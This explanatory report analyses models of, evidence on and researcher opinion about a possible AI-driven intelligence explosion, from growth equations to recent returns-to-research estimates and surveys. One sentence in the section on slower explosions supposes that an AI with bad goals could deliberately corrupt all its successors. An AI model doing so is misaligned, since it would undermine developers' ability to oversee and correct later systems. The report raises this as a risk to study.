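The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, calculated such a date for machines that do computer science. Ord gives a simpler version, similar to Wikipedia's example of computers that design faster computers. The first doubling of speed takes two years, and each later one takes half as long as the last. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, the speed becomes infinite after four years.

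In this series, the tenth doubling would have to take less than a day and a half, and the twentieth two minutes. In those two minutes, the machines would have to design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips.

In Solomonoff's own version, the cost of computing halves every four years at first, and people spend a fixed sum each year on adding artificial researchers to the human ones. The larger research community makes costs fall faster, so the same money buys more researchers. If one year's budget at the starting price buys enough artificial researchers to match the whole human computer science community, his equations reach infinity in under five years. With a tenth of that budget they take about 11 years, and with a hundredth, a little over 21.

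Solomonoff didn't believe in the infinity. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations no longer hold. He saw the fall in costs as the critical assumption, because it had always depended on radically new technologies such as the transistor. But he thought it very likely that the scientific community would grow at least a hundredfold in those eleven years. He compared the result to presenting relativity, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons and computers to humanity in a single year.

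### Where diminishing returns come in

Solomonoff also assumed that a given number of researchers would go on cutting costs at the same rate, however many discoveries they had already made. The economist Charles Jones dropped that assumption in a 1995 model of economic growth:

rate of increase of A = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

This is MacAskill and Moorhouse's equation for a century of progress in a decade, with both sides multiplied by A. As before, λ allows for duplicated work and β for ideas getting harder to find. L is the number of researchers and δ is each researcher's productivity. If the number of researchers stays fixed and β is above zero, the power of A is below 1 and technology grows more slowly than exponentially. Jones suggested that technology had grown exponentially because the population had as well.

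AI could change this, because the researchers might themselves be programs. Let A now measure how efficiently AI software uses computing power, and let C be the amount of computing power available for research. If efficiency doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so L = C × A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

rate of increase of A = δ × C^λ × A^λ × A^(1 − β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

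If C stays fixed, this is the simple model again, with p = 1 + λ − β. The exponent is above 1 whenever λ is greater than β, that is, whenever the extra researchers more than make up for the harder ideas.

The returns to research effort, r, is λ divided by β, so like the growth exponent, p, it is above 1 when λ is greater than β. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, r is 2 and p is 1.5. If λ is 0.2 and β is 0.1, r is still 2, but p is only 1.1. With k at 0.5, the first system reaches infinity in four years and the second in twenty. The value of r therefore determines whether progress would speed up, but not how soon. r and p are easy to confuse, partly because they are equal when β is 1, and partly because Ord uses the letter r for the growth exponent.

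Full automation alone isn't enough to make progress run away. MacAskill and Moorhouse's values for technology as a whole, 0.75 for λ and 2.4 for β, give p = −0.65. A field with such poor returns would slow down even if programs did all the research and their number rose in proportion to A.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, apply the same substitution to AI software. They use estimates in which λ exceeds β by 0.39, so each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the last. They assume the first takes four and a half months, so the infinite series would take about 19 months. They don't expect the model to hold that far, because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware speed is limited.

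The model also leaves out part of I. J. Good's idea. When A measures efficiency, the AI researchers become more numerous but not more intelligent, which Ord calls a "labour explosion". He regards this as something of a lower bound, since the researchers could also try to make their successors more intelligent.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the simple model, anything that grows faster than an exponential becomes infinite on some date. Ord shows that this happens only because the model raises A to a power. He replaces k × A^p with a general formula, f(A), and asks how long A takes to climb.

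If A grows at f(A) units a year, gaining one more unit takes roughly 1/f(A) years. When f(A) is A² and A starts at 1, the times are roughly 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … years, a sum that stays below 1.65 however many terms are added, so A passes every level within a finite time. When f(A) is just A, the times are roughly 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … years, a sum that eventually exceeds any total, so A never reaches infinity.

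Ord points out that some formulas lie between these two. If f(A) is A × log A, growth overtakes every exponential, but A never becomes infinite in a finite time. If A starts at 10 and the logarithm is natural, A would be about 520 after one year, 25 million after two and more than 10^20 after three. This is the doubly exponential curve that Kurzweil preferred. It could arise if each AI researcher's productivity rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of AI researchers. Ord concedes that this is a narrow case, because duplicated work or harder ideas could easily make growth slower than this.

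Rising growth rates don't prove that a mathematical singularity is coming. If an AI's capability rose by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third, it would still be finite at every date, even if the pattern continued for ever. Without an assumption about the formula, measurements over a limited period can't show whether capability would become infinite at some date, because that depends on how f(A) behaves at every capability level above those measured.

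### The time it takes to go round the loop

All these equations treat improvement as continuous, but developers have to build an AI before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the time for one turn of the loop the *generation time*, a term he takes from the study of populations, diseases and nuclear chain reactions. When a microphone stands 30 metres from a loudspeaker, the feedback grows in steps of about a tenth of a second, short enough that a continuous equation works well enough. The steps in AI research could be much longer. A program might redesign the software tools around it in seconds, but a better method for training models takes months, and a successor to the machines that print chips takes decades.

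If f(A) is A² and A starts at 1, the continuous equation reaches infinity after one year. If the system instead receives its improvements only once a year, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, about 3.3 million. A grows extraordinarily fast but never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of improvements can happen before any date and each adds a finite amount. The same is true whenever the generation time has a minimum, whether it is a year or a millisecond.

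Ord turns this into a theorem. Let T_n be the time that the nth turn takes and ΔA_n the amount that it adds to A. Then A becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if:

1. T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + … has a finite total, and
2. ΔA_1 + ΔA_2 + ΔA_3 + … grows without limit.

The turns must get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time, and the gains must not shrink so quickly that their total is finite. Ord names the first requirement after Zeno, the Greek philosopher who divided a journey into infinitely many smaller steps.

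If the first condition fails, only finitely many turns happen before any given date, so A is still finite then. If the second fails, A stays below some ceiling however many turns there are. If both hold, a finite number of turns takes A past any given level, and those turns are over before the date by which the infinite series of turns is complete. A therefore passes every level before that date.

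Solomonoff's machines meet both conditions, since their generation times add up to four years and their speed doubles without end. They would still meet both if each generation added only a fixed amount of speed, as long as the generation times kept halving. Larger gains can't make up for generations that take too long, which Ord illustrates with two extreme cases.

In one case, the nth turn takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A rises to 2, then 8, then 2,048, and then a number with 620 digits, all in just over two years. But A never becomes infinite, because the turn times, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, have no finite total. In the other case, the nth turn takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is slightly less, and adds only 1/n to A. After four turns, A has risen from 1 to only about 3, but it reaches a mathematical singularity, where it becomes infinite, about a hundred years after the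 start.

Thousands of AI researchers could finish improvements at different times rather than in turns. Ord models this with a continuous equation in which the rate of increase depends on how capable the system was some time earlier. If that delay is fixed, a singularity is still ruled out.

It does depend on whether the delay between generations has a minimum, which mathematics can't settle. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero. He is probably right, since each generation requires some physical process, which takes time. An AI may be able to redesign its tools in seconds, but that improves only a small part of the system, and it would soon run out of useful changes if the model itself stayed the same.

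### Why a slower explosion may still be dangerous

Growth can be very fast without ever becoming infinite. Chan and colleagues note that training a leading model can take three months or more. If three months were the shortest possible turn and each turn doubled A, growth would be only exponential, but A would still increase sixteenfold in a year. If developers could complete a turn in a week and each turn added 10 per cent, A would increase about 142-fold in a year.

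Ord thinks an intelligence explosion might well go through several phases. Growth would start at the exponential pace of human research, then speed up as AI takes over and each round of improvement takes less time. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth would settle at a much faster exponential pace, and finally it would level off. The limit on growth might come from physics, or earlier from the type of chip, the training method or a lack of suitable data. An explosion could therefore stop short of the greatest possible intelligence, but it could also go far beyond the human level.

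Faster AI research could cause problems even if the shape of the curve did not change. If AI made research ten times faster, a company six months behind the leader would be behind by what used to be five years' work. Ord also worries that safety research and society's ability to respond would not speed up as much, and that people would lose the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems. A single AI with bad goals could deliberately corrupt all its successors. He suggests that governments might require the leading laboratories to report their generation times, which would be useful even if no singularity were possible.

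A real quantity can also become infinite without anything very remarkable happening. Suppose an AI fails at 10 per cent of its tasks and the failure rate falls by one percentage point a month. The average number of tasks per failure is 10 at the start, 20 after five months, 100 after nine and infinite after ten. By then the AI makes no mistakes on those tasks, but it may still be useless at others. Ord warns that METR's measure of task length is somewhat like this, and that an infinite score would not mean infinite intelligence.

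The choice between an ordinary and a logarithmic scale matters less here than in the argument between Chalmers and Thorstad. A logarithmic scale can turn exponential growth into steady growth, but if a quantity becomes infinite on some date, its logarithm does too.

### The population that was due to become infinite

One well-known forecast of a mathematical singularity has already reached its date. In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published a paper in *Science* on the growth of the world's population. Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. But people can communicate and cooperate, so the three researchers supposed that a larger human population would grow faster. They fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958:

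population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The formula corresponds to a p of about 2.01 in the simple model of growth, and it matched the estimates with a typical error of about 7 per cent. It divides by zero at 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026. According to the paper, its readers' great-great-grandchildren would not starve, because they would be "squeezed to death".

For a while the forecast did well. The formula gives 3.6 billion people for the middle of 1975, when the actual population was about 4 billion. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published a paper in *Science* called *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. According to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026), the formula was more accurate than many demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s, and the population began to fall behind it around 1993.

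The formula gives a world population of about 470 billion on 1 July 2026. The United Nations projection for that day, in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), was 8.3 billion. The formula also gives a growth rate of about 265 per cent a year, while the projected rate for 2026 was 0.83 per cent.

The passing of the date therefore added almost nothing to what people already knew. It wasn't a strict test, because von Foerster and his colleagues had given a margin of five and a half years either way, which allows a date as late as 2032. But if the date moves to 2032 and the rest of the formula stays the same, the formula gives about 31 billion people in the middle of 2026. The margin was probably too narrow anyway. *End of the world in 2026?* offers an interactive version of the formula, in which a doomsday around 2100 also fits reasonably well.

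The assumption that a larger population would keep growing faster proved wrong. Growth peaked at 2.28 per cent in 1963, according to Statistics Times' *World population* (2025), and then slowed as people had fewer children. The formula still describes much of the history before 1960 fairly well, and its failure after that doesn't show that every such feedback loop will break down. The paper's subtitle also made the forecast conditional on the population growing as it had for two thousand years. Its authors wanted people to cut the birth rate to about half, and the rate is now slightly below half its 1960 level. Someone who warns of an intelligence explosion and asks governments to prevent it could likewise see the predicted date pass without having been wrong about the danger.

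Ord's theorem would have ruled out an infinite population in advance, because human generation time has a minimum. A pregnancy takes about nine months, and a baby needs years to become a parent. Some reports on the forecast also got the type of growth wrong. UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026) calls the assumed growth exponential, but exponential growth would never have made the population infinite.

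Von Foerster and his colleagues were confident partly because their method would have given better answers over time. They calculated that Charlemagne could have used it to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. All those predictions relied on the same link between population and growth, so their agreement couldn't show that the link would last. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion also rely on a link, between better AI and faster research. Researchers can check that link directly, long before any predicted date, by measuring how much AI speeds up their work and whether each improvement takes more effort than the last.

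## What the evidence on AI-run research shows

Economists have begun to measure whether better AI speeds up AI research enough to keep progress accelerating. Most estimate r, the returns to research effort, which must stay above 1 for progress to speed up once AI does all the research. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. More recent estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, and much depends on whether automated researchers could make progress without more computing power.

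### Estimating r from past research

The parameter r is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when research effort doubles, so an r of 2 means that doubling the effort makes the software four times as efficient. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. They measured effort by counting the papers published in each field. To measure efficiency, they used earlier estimates of how quickly better software had reduced the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. For language models, the computing power needed has fallen by about two-thirds every year.

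Their central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9, with language models the highest. Chan and colleagues, who use these estimates, report that the 90 per cent interval for language models lies entirely above the threshold of 1, though only just, running from 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields run from 0.73 to 2.09 and from 0.38 to 2.71, so r could easily be below 1 in those fields.

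The count of papers is a poor measure of effort because ideas move between fields. Language models, for example, rely on a design feature called residual connections, which came largely from work on computer vision. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average rate of software progress for each field, so they had to assume that progress was steady. In addition, companies were rapidly buying more chips throughout this period. Some software improvements bring large gains only in very large models, as Chan and colleagues point out, so part of what looks like a return on research may be a return on chips. In that case, r would be lower than the historical estimates suggest if companies stopped adding chips.

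Ho and Whitfill tried a second method for language models, based on what OpenAI had put into research between 2022 and 2025. If software progress is steady, r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs:

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

The growth rates are in natural logarithms, and mean that efficiency grew about threefold a year, OpenAI's spending on computing power 3.7-fold and its staff 2.3-fold. Computing power gets a weight of 0.67 because it took up roughly two-thirds of the research budget. The result is slightly below 1, whereas the count of papers gave 1.9, so two reasonable ways of measuring effort put language models on opposite sides of the threshold. Including universities would raise this estimate, because companies like OpenAI also use ideas from universities, where staff and computing power have probably grown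 more slowly.

### Ten times faster in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues average the more favourable estimates for the three fields and get 1.40 for λ, the effect of extra researchers, and 1.01 for β, the growing difficulty of finding ideas. With these values, each doubling of software efficiency would take 76 per cent as long as the one before.

Going ten times faster requires about 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine. If the first takes four and a half months, the total is:

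4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, AI would make a year's worth of progress at today's pace in about five weeks. The calculation assumes that:

1. AI does all the work of AI research from the start.
2. Effective research labour rises in proportion to software efficiency.
3. Shortages of computing power and data don't hold research back.
4. λ and β keep their historical values while software becomes about 500 times as efficient.
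5. At the start, efficiency doubles every four and a half months.

The second assumption is sound if AI becomes cheaper to run. If it becomes cheaper to train, a company gets better AI researchers rather than more of them. Chan and colleagues admit that treating this improvement as a proportional increase in labour is questionable.

A λ of 1.40 is also hard to believe. It would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, although researchers often duplicate one another's work. Ho and Whitfill call this unrealistic and hope that r, the ratio of λ to β, is more reliable than either number. The result doesn't depend much on λ if r stays the same. With a λ of 1 and a β of 0.72, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months.

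The fifth assumption could make the forecast too slow. The doubling time is now roughly four and a half months, but full automation might suddenly increase research labour. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day. On a test of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in up to eight hours, a researcher's working day. OpenAI could therefore run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, though the estimate could be ten times too high or too low. It also assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's systems.

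The third assumption matters most. AI researchers need computing power for experiments as well as for running themselves. Ho and Whitfill consider what would happen if computing power stayed fixed and extra researchers could only partly make up for it. In the standard formula they use, this cuts r to a third and puts all their central estimates below 1. With the same correction, each doubling in the calculation would take about 46 per cent longer than the last, so the nine doublings would take more than 23 years instead of 17 months.

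### Can more researchers make up for fewer chips?

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to answer this from companies' past spending. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and companies that can easily replace one with the other should respond by buying much more computing power per researcher. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how strongly they respond. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing power, computing power per researcher rises by σ per cent.

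If σ is above 1, researchers and computing power can largely replace each other, and an explosion is possible with a fixed number of chips. If σ is below 1, adding AI researchers eventually achieves almost nothing. An explosion is then possible only if each discovery makes the next one so much easier that a fixed number of human researchers would also make ever faster progress, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

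They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. σ is 2.58 in their baseline model, which counts raw computing power, and −0.10 in their frontier experiments model, which counts how many near-full-size experiments a company can run. The model doesn't allow negative values, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

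The models disagree because the largest AI systems grew so quickly. A unit of computing power became cheaper and companies bought far more of it, so in the baseline model it counts as a cheap replacement for labour. But the price of a full-size experiment rose faster than wages, because each year it needed more computing power. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing power, which in the frontier experiments model suggests that they couldn't replace the experiments with more researchers.

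The data are too weak to choose between these models. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for the computing power that companies used in research, so they assumed it was always a third of what companies used for training, the ratio a press report had given for OpenAI in 2024. This effectively fixes the number of full-size experiments for a decade, and they warn that it could make the frontier experiments estimate badly wrong. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite a later estimate that final training runs took only a tenth of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, which suggests a very different ratio. The baseline model also has a problem, because if it were right, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed σ, but it changed the result completely.

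Better software also lets a company run more experiments on the same chips, which might ease the bottleneck. But if the company uses those gains to train more powerful models, and experiments have to scale up with the models, the number of useful experiments doesn't rise.

Software progress might accelerate a lot before even a real bottleneck limits it. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a case in which σ is about 0.83. An unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold, enough to fit ten years of progress into four months. If σ is close to zero, there would be almost no acceleration.

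### Tasks that AI can't do

Ho and Whitfill's estimates describe research that AI has fully automated, but some tasks may be hard to automate for a long time. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek model software research, hardware research and the wider economy as a network of feedback loops in *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (2026). In their model, according to Chan and colleagues, an intelligence explosion is possible in principle while people still do some of the work, provided that AI takes over tasks in both kinds of research quickly enough. There is little evidence on which tasks will be hardest to automate or how much they would slow everything else down.

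In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) tries to measure how fast automation has to be. His model separates AI's capability (the share of research tasks it can do) from its efficiency (how much research it does with a given amount of computing power). Most earlier models combine the two, and he objects that this would let enough first-year computer science students replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

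Suppose AI can do nine-tenths of research tasks and a company can run unlimited amounts of it. Thorstad's tenfold limit is what Tadepalli's model gives in the extreme case where extra work on one task can't make up for too little work on another. In Tadepalli's main estimate, tasks can partly make up for one another, and the tasks that only people can do limit research output to about 370 times what the human researchers could produce alone.

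To keep accelerating, AI has to improve in both capability and efficiency. If it becomes more efficient but doesn't learn new tasks, the work still done by people slows the rest. If it learns new tasks but doesn't become more efficient, the same chips have to cover more work. Tadepalli therefore calculates a separate return for each, and both must be above 1. He estimates 3.45 for capability (95 per cent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). In simulations that allow for this uncertainty, an explosion happens 49 per cent of the time.

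He estimated AI's capability from METR's measurements of the length of tasks it can complete and from how long different research tasks take people. This works only if a task's length is a good guide to its difficulty for AI. Choosing a promising research question may take a person an hour and still be harder to automate than a week of programming.

Tadepalli also counts only the computing power needed to run AI researchers, not what they need for experiments or for training new models. The 49 per cent is therefore closer to the chance of an explosion if Whitfill and Wu's bottleneck does not matter, and the chance is lower if it does.

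### Is the feedback strong enough now?

Cunningham and colleagues ask a more immediate question, which is whether the improvements companies are making already produce enough extra research to keep progress accelerating by themselves. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of software efficiency on AI capability > 1

The calculation sets r, the return to research, at 1 because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines AI systems' results on many tests. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index, which corresponds to 6.5 for the third quantity. To meet the condition, each extra point on the index would have to raise research effort by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point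 more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to raise Anthropic's research effort by about 15 per cent.

The best available comparison gives a lower number. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's staff later estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded.

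Cunningham and colleagues are probably right that the feedback hasn't been strong enough so far. If r were 1.9, as Ho and Whitfill's count of papers suggests for language models, the threshold would be only about 8 per cent, and 9 per cent would seem to be enough. But the 9 per cent is probably far too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and their work is only one of the things that research requires. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a twofold gain over 16 points would be about 4 per cent a point.

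That could change soon, because recent models seem to help much more than earlier ones. An average over 16 points can hide a sharp rise near the end. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last nine points, the feedback would have been just strong enough. Chan and colleagues also think productivity gains are below the threshold but probably approaching it.

Crossing the threshold might produce only a short spurt of progress. AI is most useful where a computer can check the result quickly, such as making a program run faster. But if a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, its speed can at most double. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents to robots that can pick only the apples within their reach. The robots might clear the lower branches very quickly, after which progress would depend on the people who can reach higher.

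### What the companies report

AI companies know more about AI-run research than outsiders do, but they mostly publish figures on how much they use AI. Anthropic says that AI wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it approved in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. Its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. More code doesn't necessarily mean more progress, especially when extra lines take almost no effort to write. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, which shows that its staff find AI valuable but not how much they have discovered with it.

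Anthropic's index of research automation, published in September 2026, comes closer to measuring research. It estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads", meaning Claude does the work with only high-level human supervision. The share rose from 1 per cent in March to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so errors in their ratings could distort both the level and the trend.

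In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the company nevertheless reported no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI. The two findings are compatible, because if the 26 per cent were a share of working time and AI did that part instantly, while everything else took as long as before, research would be only about 35 per cent faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI can't yet design and develop its own successor without people, and that this outcome "is not inevitable".

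Some evidence suggests that AI can help choose what to work on. In an April 2026 comparison by Anthropic, its model Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for models from 2025. An automated system has also produced a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine learning conference, though workshops can have lower standards than the main conference. But OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish within hours or days.

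In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested the whole research process by giving AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to show how often this would happen, and the judges had already answered the same questions in their own way. Still, the study shows why a company could hand over most of its coding to AI without getting much closer to automating research.

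El Louadi went further in November 2025, arguing that people had come up with every major advance in AI design since 2023. He also published a graph of AI progress since 2012 that shows no sign of self-improvement. But he calculated the curve from the growth in computing power and a standard formula for how much this should improve a model, so it couldn't have shown an acceleration caused by better software. His point about the origin of new ideas is stronger, and an increase in AI-written code doesn't refute it.

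### The measurements that would settle most

The most useful number to know would be the rate at which AI software becomes more efficient. Published estimates for language models range from 1.5-fold a year in small models to tenfold for all software improvements together. Tadepalli calculates that knowing this rate would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion is possible in his model, compared with 24 per cent for all the other inputs combined. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress leads to an explosion, while 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth do.

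Outsiders can't measure the rate of software progress well because companies have published little about the computing power they have used for training since 2024. Outsiders would also need results for models of different sizes, because some software improvements may work only in ever larger models. If most do, software progress would slow once companies stopped adding chips, however many AI researchers they had.

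Companies could also publish how they divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI. This would show how quickly research inputs are growing, which would improve estimates of r. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much companies spend on running AI for their own research.

To test Whitfill and Wu's models directly, Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and comparing their progress. A cheaper test would be to ask research managers how much more they could achieve with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing power, or both. The baseline model would be closer to the truth if doubling the researchers alone achieved nearly as much as doubling both, and the frontier experiments model would be closer if it achieved almost nothing. Companies could also check whether methods that work in small experiments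 still work at full size, but only a few have enough chips to do so.

One reader of Ho and Whitfill's post doubted that we would learn much more from such experiments than from existing machine learning research. He suggested studying the tasks that AI would have to take over, and whether it is overcoming obstacles such as its need for large amounts of data. This would be a good way to find the bottlenecks that Davidson and his co-authors worry about, though it wouldn't show how much research depends on chips.

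The current strength of the feedback may be the easiest thing to test. A company could give a new model to randomly chosen research teams and leave the others with the previous one for a few months. If the new model scored two points higher on the Epoch index, the teams using it would have to get roughly a third more research done than the others to reach Cunningham and colleagues' threshold. The company would need to judge the value of the research, because counting lines of code would repeat the problem with the figures it already publishes.

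## What AI researchers have thought, from 2009 to 2026

In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society, set up a panel on the long-term effects of AI research. Some of its members thought that outsiders had begun to see the subject as urgent, partly because of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and a forthcoming film of the same name. The panel was the first of several attempts to find out what AI researchers believed.

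### The panel at Asilomar

AAAI's president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, chaired the panel with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, among them Barbara Grosz, Sheila McIlraith, Tom Mitchell and Andrew Ng. They talked by email and phone for several months, and most of them met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California. The chairs chose Asilomar partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the dangers of genetic engineering.

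*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and a "coming singularity". The panel was equally sceptical that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. It suggested that researchers should tell the public how unlikely these radical outcomes were, explain why scientists felt comfortable, and draw attention to nearer problems. Another group on the panel worked on some of these nearer problems, such as privacy and the chance that criminals or hostile governments would use AI to write better computer viruses.

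Horvitz and Selman gave no count of opinions and hardly any reasons for the scepticism. Their closest thing to an argument was a comparison with the biologists of 1975, who had faced sudden advances and a moratorium on their research. AI, by contrast, had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", which many in the field found disappointingly slow. That was a fair reason not to expect an explosion soon, but it has little bearing on Good's argument, which concerns what happens after machines take over AI research.

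The panel's advice was also slightly inconsistent. Some members wanted more research to define "intelligence explosion" properly and work out how likely the different kinds were, and it was early to reassure the public before that was done.

AI researchers had their own reasons to dislike predictions. An academic AI researcher explains in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) that AI had earned a bad reputation by promising too much. Researchers learned from the periods of disappointment that followed, known as AI winters, to value solid results over forecasts. The senior researchers on a 2009 panel would have remembered at least one of these winters.

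### The first numbers

The philosopher Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, and *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) is a reposted copy of their results. They asked the experts when there would be high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median estimate was an even chance of HLMI by some time between 2040 and 2050.

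They then asked how soon machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median estimates were a 10 per cent chance within two years of HLMI and 75 per cent within thirty. Most respondents therefore expected superintelligence to follow human-level AI, but over decades, as in Chalmers's cautious version of the argument.

Only 170 people replied, and 72 of them had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, where one would expect to meet believers. The 29 from a list of the hundred most cited AI researchers were more doubtful. Their median estimates of the chance of superintelligence were 5 per cent within two years of HLMI and 50 per cent within thirty. The second figure, though it comes from a small group, is hard to reconcile with the message that the AAAI panel wanted to send the public.

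### An argument with even odds

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has since surveyed much larger groups of researchers who publish at the main AI conferences, with 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. It defined HLMI more strictly than Müller and Bostrom had, requiring that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

Some respondents to the surveys rated the chance that an argument for an intelligence explosion is "broadly correct", choosing one of five probability bands. The argument was roughly that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI, and that this feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years.

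The median answer was in the middle band, 41–60 per cent, in 2016, 2022 and 2023. It only just got there the first time. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the answers for 2016:

| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% |
| About even (41–60%) | 21% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% |

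Exactly half of the rounded total lies in the two lowest bands, so a few different answers would have moved the median down to "unlikely". The most common answer was "quite unlikely". By 2022, 54 per cent of respondents chose the middle band or a higher one. "About even" fairly describes the median, but it does not show that researchers disagreed about as much as the five bands allowed.

Survey respondents also estimated the chance of machines "vastly better than humans at all professions" within two years of HLMI, and the median was 10 per cent. This need not conflict with the even odds they gave an argument for an intelligence explosion, because the two questions are about different things.

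The argument concerns the speed of progress within five years, while the second question concerns how good the machines have become within two. If the argument is correct, progress might start at its normal pace when HLMI arrives and speed up smoothly until it is ten times faster five years later. The first two years would then bring only about 3.3 years' worth of progress at the old pace, and the full five years would bring nearly twenty. Somebody who expected this could reasonably doubt that machines would be vastly better than people at everything after two years.

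Answers to another question in 2016 fit this reading. The median respondent gave a 20 per cent chance that global technological progress would increase dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80 per cent chance within thirty. The argument is also only that the loop "could" have this effect, so a respondent may accept it without predicting that it will. Because AI Impacts gave different questions to different people, the two medians may not describe any one researcher's beliefs.

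The answers are still in some tension. AI might do nearly all research well before it can do every human job better and more cheaply. In that case the feedback loop would have been running for some time when HLMI arrived, and 10 per cent could be too low. The surveys didn't ask respondents which would come first.

### Earlier dates, same odds

Researchers' answers about the explosion stayed in the same band, but they came to expect human-level AI much sooner. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, lists the year by which each survey put the chance of HLMI at 50 per cent: 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest.

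Researchers' views changed most between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. These releases apparently persuaded many researchers that machines would soon match people, but not that a runaway process would follow. This makes sense if they saw better language models as evidence about AI's abilities, which they could observe for themselves, but not about returns to research, which hardly anyone had measured by then.

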